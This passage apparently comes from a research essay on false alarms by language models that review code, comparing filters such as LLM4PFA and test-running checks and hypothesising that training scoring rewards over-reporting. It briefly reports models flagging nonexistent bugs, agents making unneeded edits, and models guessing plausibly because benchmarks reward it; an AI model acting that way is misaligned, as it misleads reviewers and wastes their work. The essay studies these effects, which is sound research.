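| Filter | Real bugs kept | False alarms removed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 62% | 52% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 79% | 38% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 59% | 72% |
| LLM4PFA | 79% | 98% |

The instruction to reason step by step mostly moved the threshold for reporting a bug. Qwen kept more of the real bugs but also more of the false alarms. LLM4PFA kept the same share of real bugs and removed nearly all the false alarms, so it was better at telling the two apart. It uses program analysis to extract the conditions that must hold for the program to reach the suspected error, and the model then works out whether they can all be true together. The basic prompt gives the model less information, and with it none of the four models did much better than guessing.

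Across the four models, LLM4PFA removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms but also discarded 12% to 25% of the real bugs. With Claude Opus 4, which lost the fewest, Tencent's reviewers would have about 112 alarms to read instead of 433, but the filter would discard 13 of the 105 real bugs. Du and colleagues note that this is short of the 90% of real bugs that companies expect a filter to keep, and suggest using it to replace only one round of human review.

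Accuracy alone would have been a poor measure of these filters. LineVul, an older model trained to find vulnerabilities, labelled every alarm false and so discarded all 105 real bugs. It was still 76% accurate, well above Qwen's 55% with the basic prompt.

### Second opinions and checks that run

A second model that only rereads the same code helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first, as with a second validator of clean items. Suppose system A reports a problem only when a second reviewer with the same error rates agrees. If their mistakes are independent, false alarms fall from 60% to 36% while detection falls only from 95% to about 90%, which is better than a higher threshold could achieve. If the second reviewer is a copy that makes exactly the same mistakes, both rates stay the same.

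Checking a finding by running code adds evidence that doesn't depend on either model's opinion. In the median example, a similar model might well agree that the function reorders the caller's list, but a test can call the function with the list 3, 1, 2 and compare the order before and after. If the order is unchanged, the finding is false. Similarly, a proof of concept can test a reported vulnerability, and computer algebra can check whether two expressions in a paper are equal.

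Jin and Chen built a filter on this principle. When a model rejects a program and proposes a fix, the filter runs both versions on the collection's own tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes. It overturns the rejection if both versions pass and behave alike, or if only the original passes. If only the fix passes, the rejection stands. If both fail, the filter goes back to the collection's own tests and lets the model judge again, up to twice.

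On HumanEval, the filter reduced the five models' average false-alarm rate from 55% to 16%, while the share of buggy programs they accepted rose only from about 3.7% to 4.6%. GPT-4o's results show that the filter did more than shift the threshold for rejecting programs. It overturned two-thirds of GPT-4o's rejections of correct programs. Overturning rejections at random at that rate would also have let through two-thirds of the buggy programs, but the filter let through only 1.8%.

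This evaluation favors the filter because the correct programs are reference solutions, which should pass the collection's tests. A team with tests that good could run them on the code directly and would have little need for the model's verdict. The remaining false alarms may come from mistakes in GPT-4o's extra tests or from rejections without a usable fix. On QuixBugs, where the tests are often shallow, the filter let through slightly more buggy programs for most models.

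An executable check is also better at confirming a finding than at ruling one out. If a proof of concept crashes the program, there is usually a real bug, although the proof may call a function in a way the rest of the program never does. If it doesn't crash the program, the bug may still exist but need unusual timing or a particular machine. A team that discards every finding without a working proof will lose some real bugs, and only defect items can show how many. Relying on an external checker, as in *Fixed or Deleted?*, can also leave real bugs in place, because an agent that acts only on the checker's list will not fix the bugs that the checker misses.

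### What training may teach

A model already has some tendency to report problems before anyone changes the prompt or adds checks. One hypothesis is that this tendency comes partly from training on tasks that give no credit for "nothing found". This hypothesis extends an argument by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025). In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, they compare language models to students who guess on hard exam questions, and argue that models make plausible false statements partly because training and evaluation reward guessing more than admitting uncertainty.

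Guessing is always worthwhile if a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know", just as reporting any possible finding is worthwhile if false ones carry no penalty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight well-known benchmarks, including SWE-bench, that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of existing benchmarks rather than only add new tests for hallucination.

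Applying this to false findings takes a further step, because "nothing is wrong" isn't an admission of uncertainty. On an absence case it is the right answer, and a scorer can give it full credit. But the credit will have little effect if the training set contains few absence cases. Suppose a model earns one point for each correct verdict, and a share π of its training items have a defect. It will earn the most by reporting a problem whenever

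L > (1 − π) / π

where L is how many times more likely the evidence is on a defect item than on a clean one. If 90% of the items have defects, the limit is 1/9, so the model should report a problem even when the evidence is several times more likely on a clean item. If 3% have defects, the limit is about 32. A model that learned its threshold on the first set would report far too much on the second, even though its training gave full credit for clearing clean items.

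This shows what a score rewards, but it does not show what current models have learned from it. Some evidence suggests that the mix of training items affects how readily a model reports a problem. After Ding and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 mostly on benign functions, it became more likely to report no problem in either version of a pair. This fits the hypothesis, although the shift was towards too few reports rather than too many. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute unneeded edits in FixedBench to training, but they infer this from the agents' behaviour.

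Another possible cause is the way people rate a model's answers during training. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes how raters often prefer confident and fluent answers, which the model then learns to produce. A rater may prefer a detailed bug report to a short statement that the code is fine, particularly if the rater doesn't check the bug. The link to false findings is again an inference.

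Some results fit poorly with a strong version of the hypothesis that training teaches models to report too many problems. GPT-5-mini rarely objected to the valid questions in MMPCBench, and the models in M-GATE's grammar test leaned towards accepting incorrect sentences. Changing the prompt, with no further training, nearly tripled GPT-4o's false-alarm rate on HumanEval. If training does have this effect, it depends heavily on the task and the prompt.

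A direct test would train three copies of one model on the same defect items. The first would get no absence cases, the second would get them but no reward for correctly reporting no defect, and the third would get full reward for doing so. All three would then judge new pairs of defective and repaired items. If the hypothesis is right, the first two will raise more false alarms than the third. If they also detect more defects, by about as much as a lower reporting threshold would predict, training has changed only how readily the model reports defects, and a developer might get the same result from a prompt. If the third copy detects more defects than the others at the same false-alarm rate, training on absence cases has improved its ability to tell sound work from faulty work.
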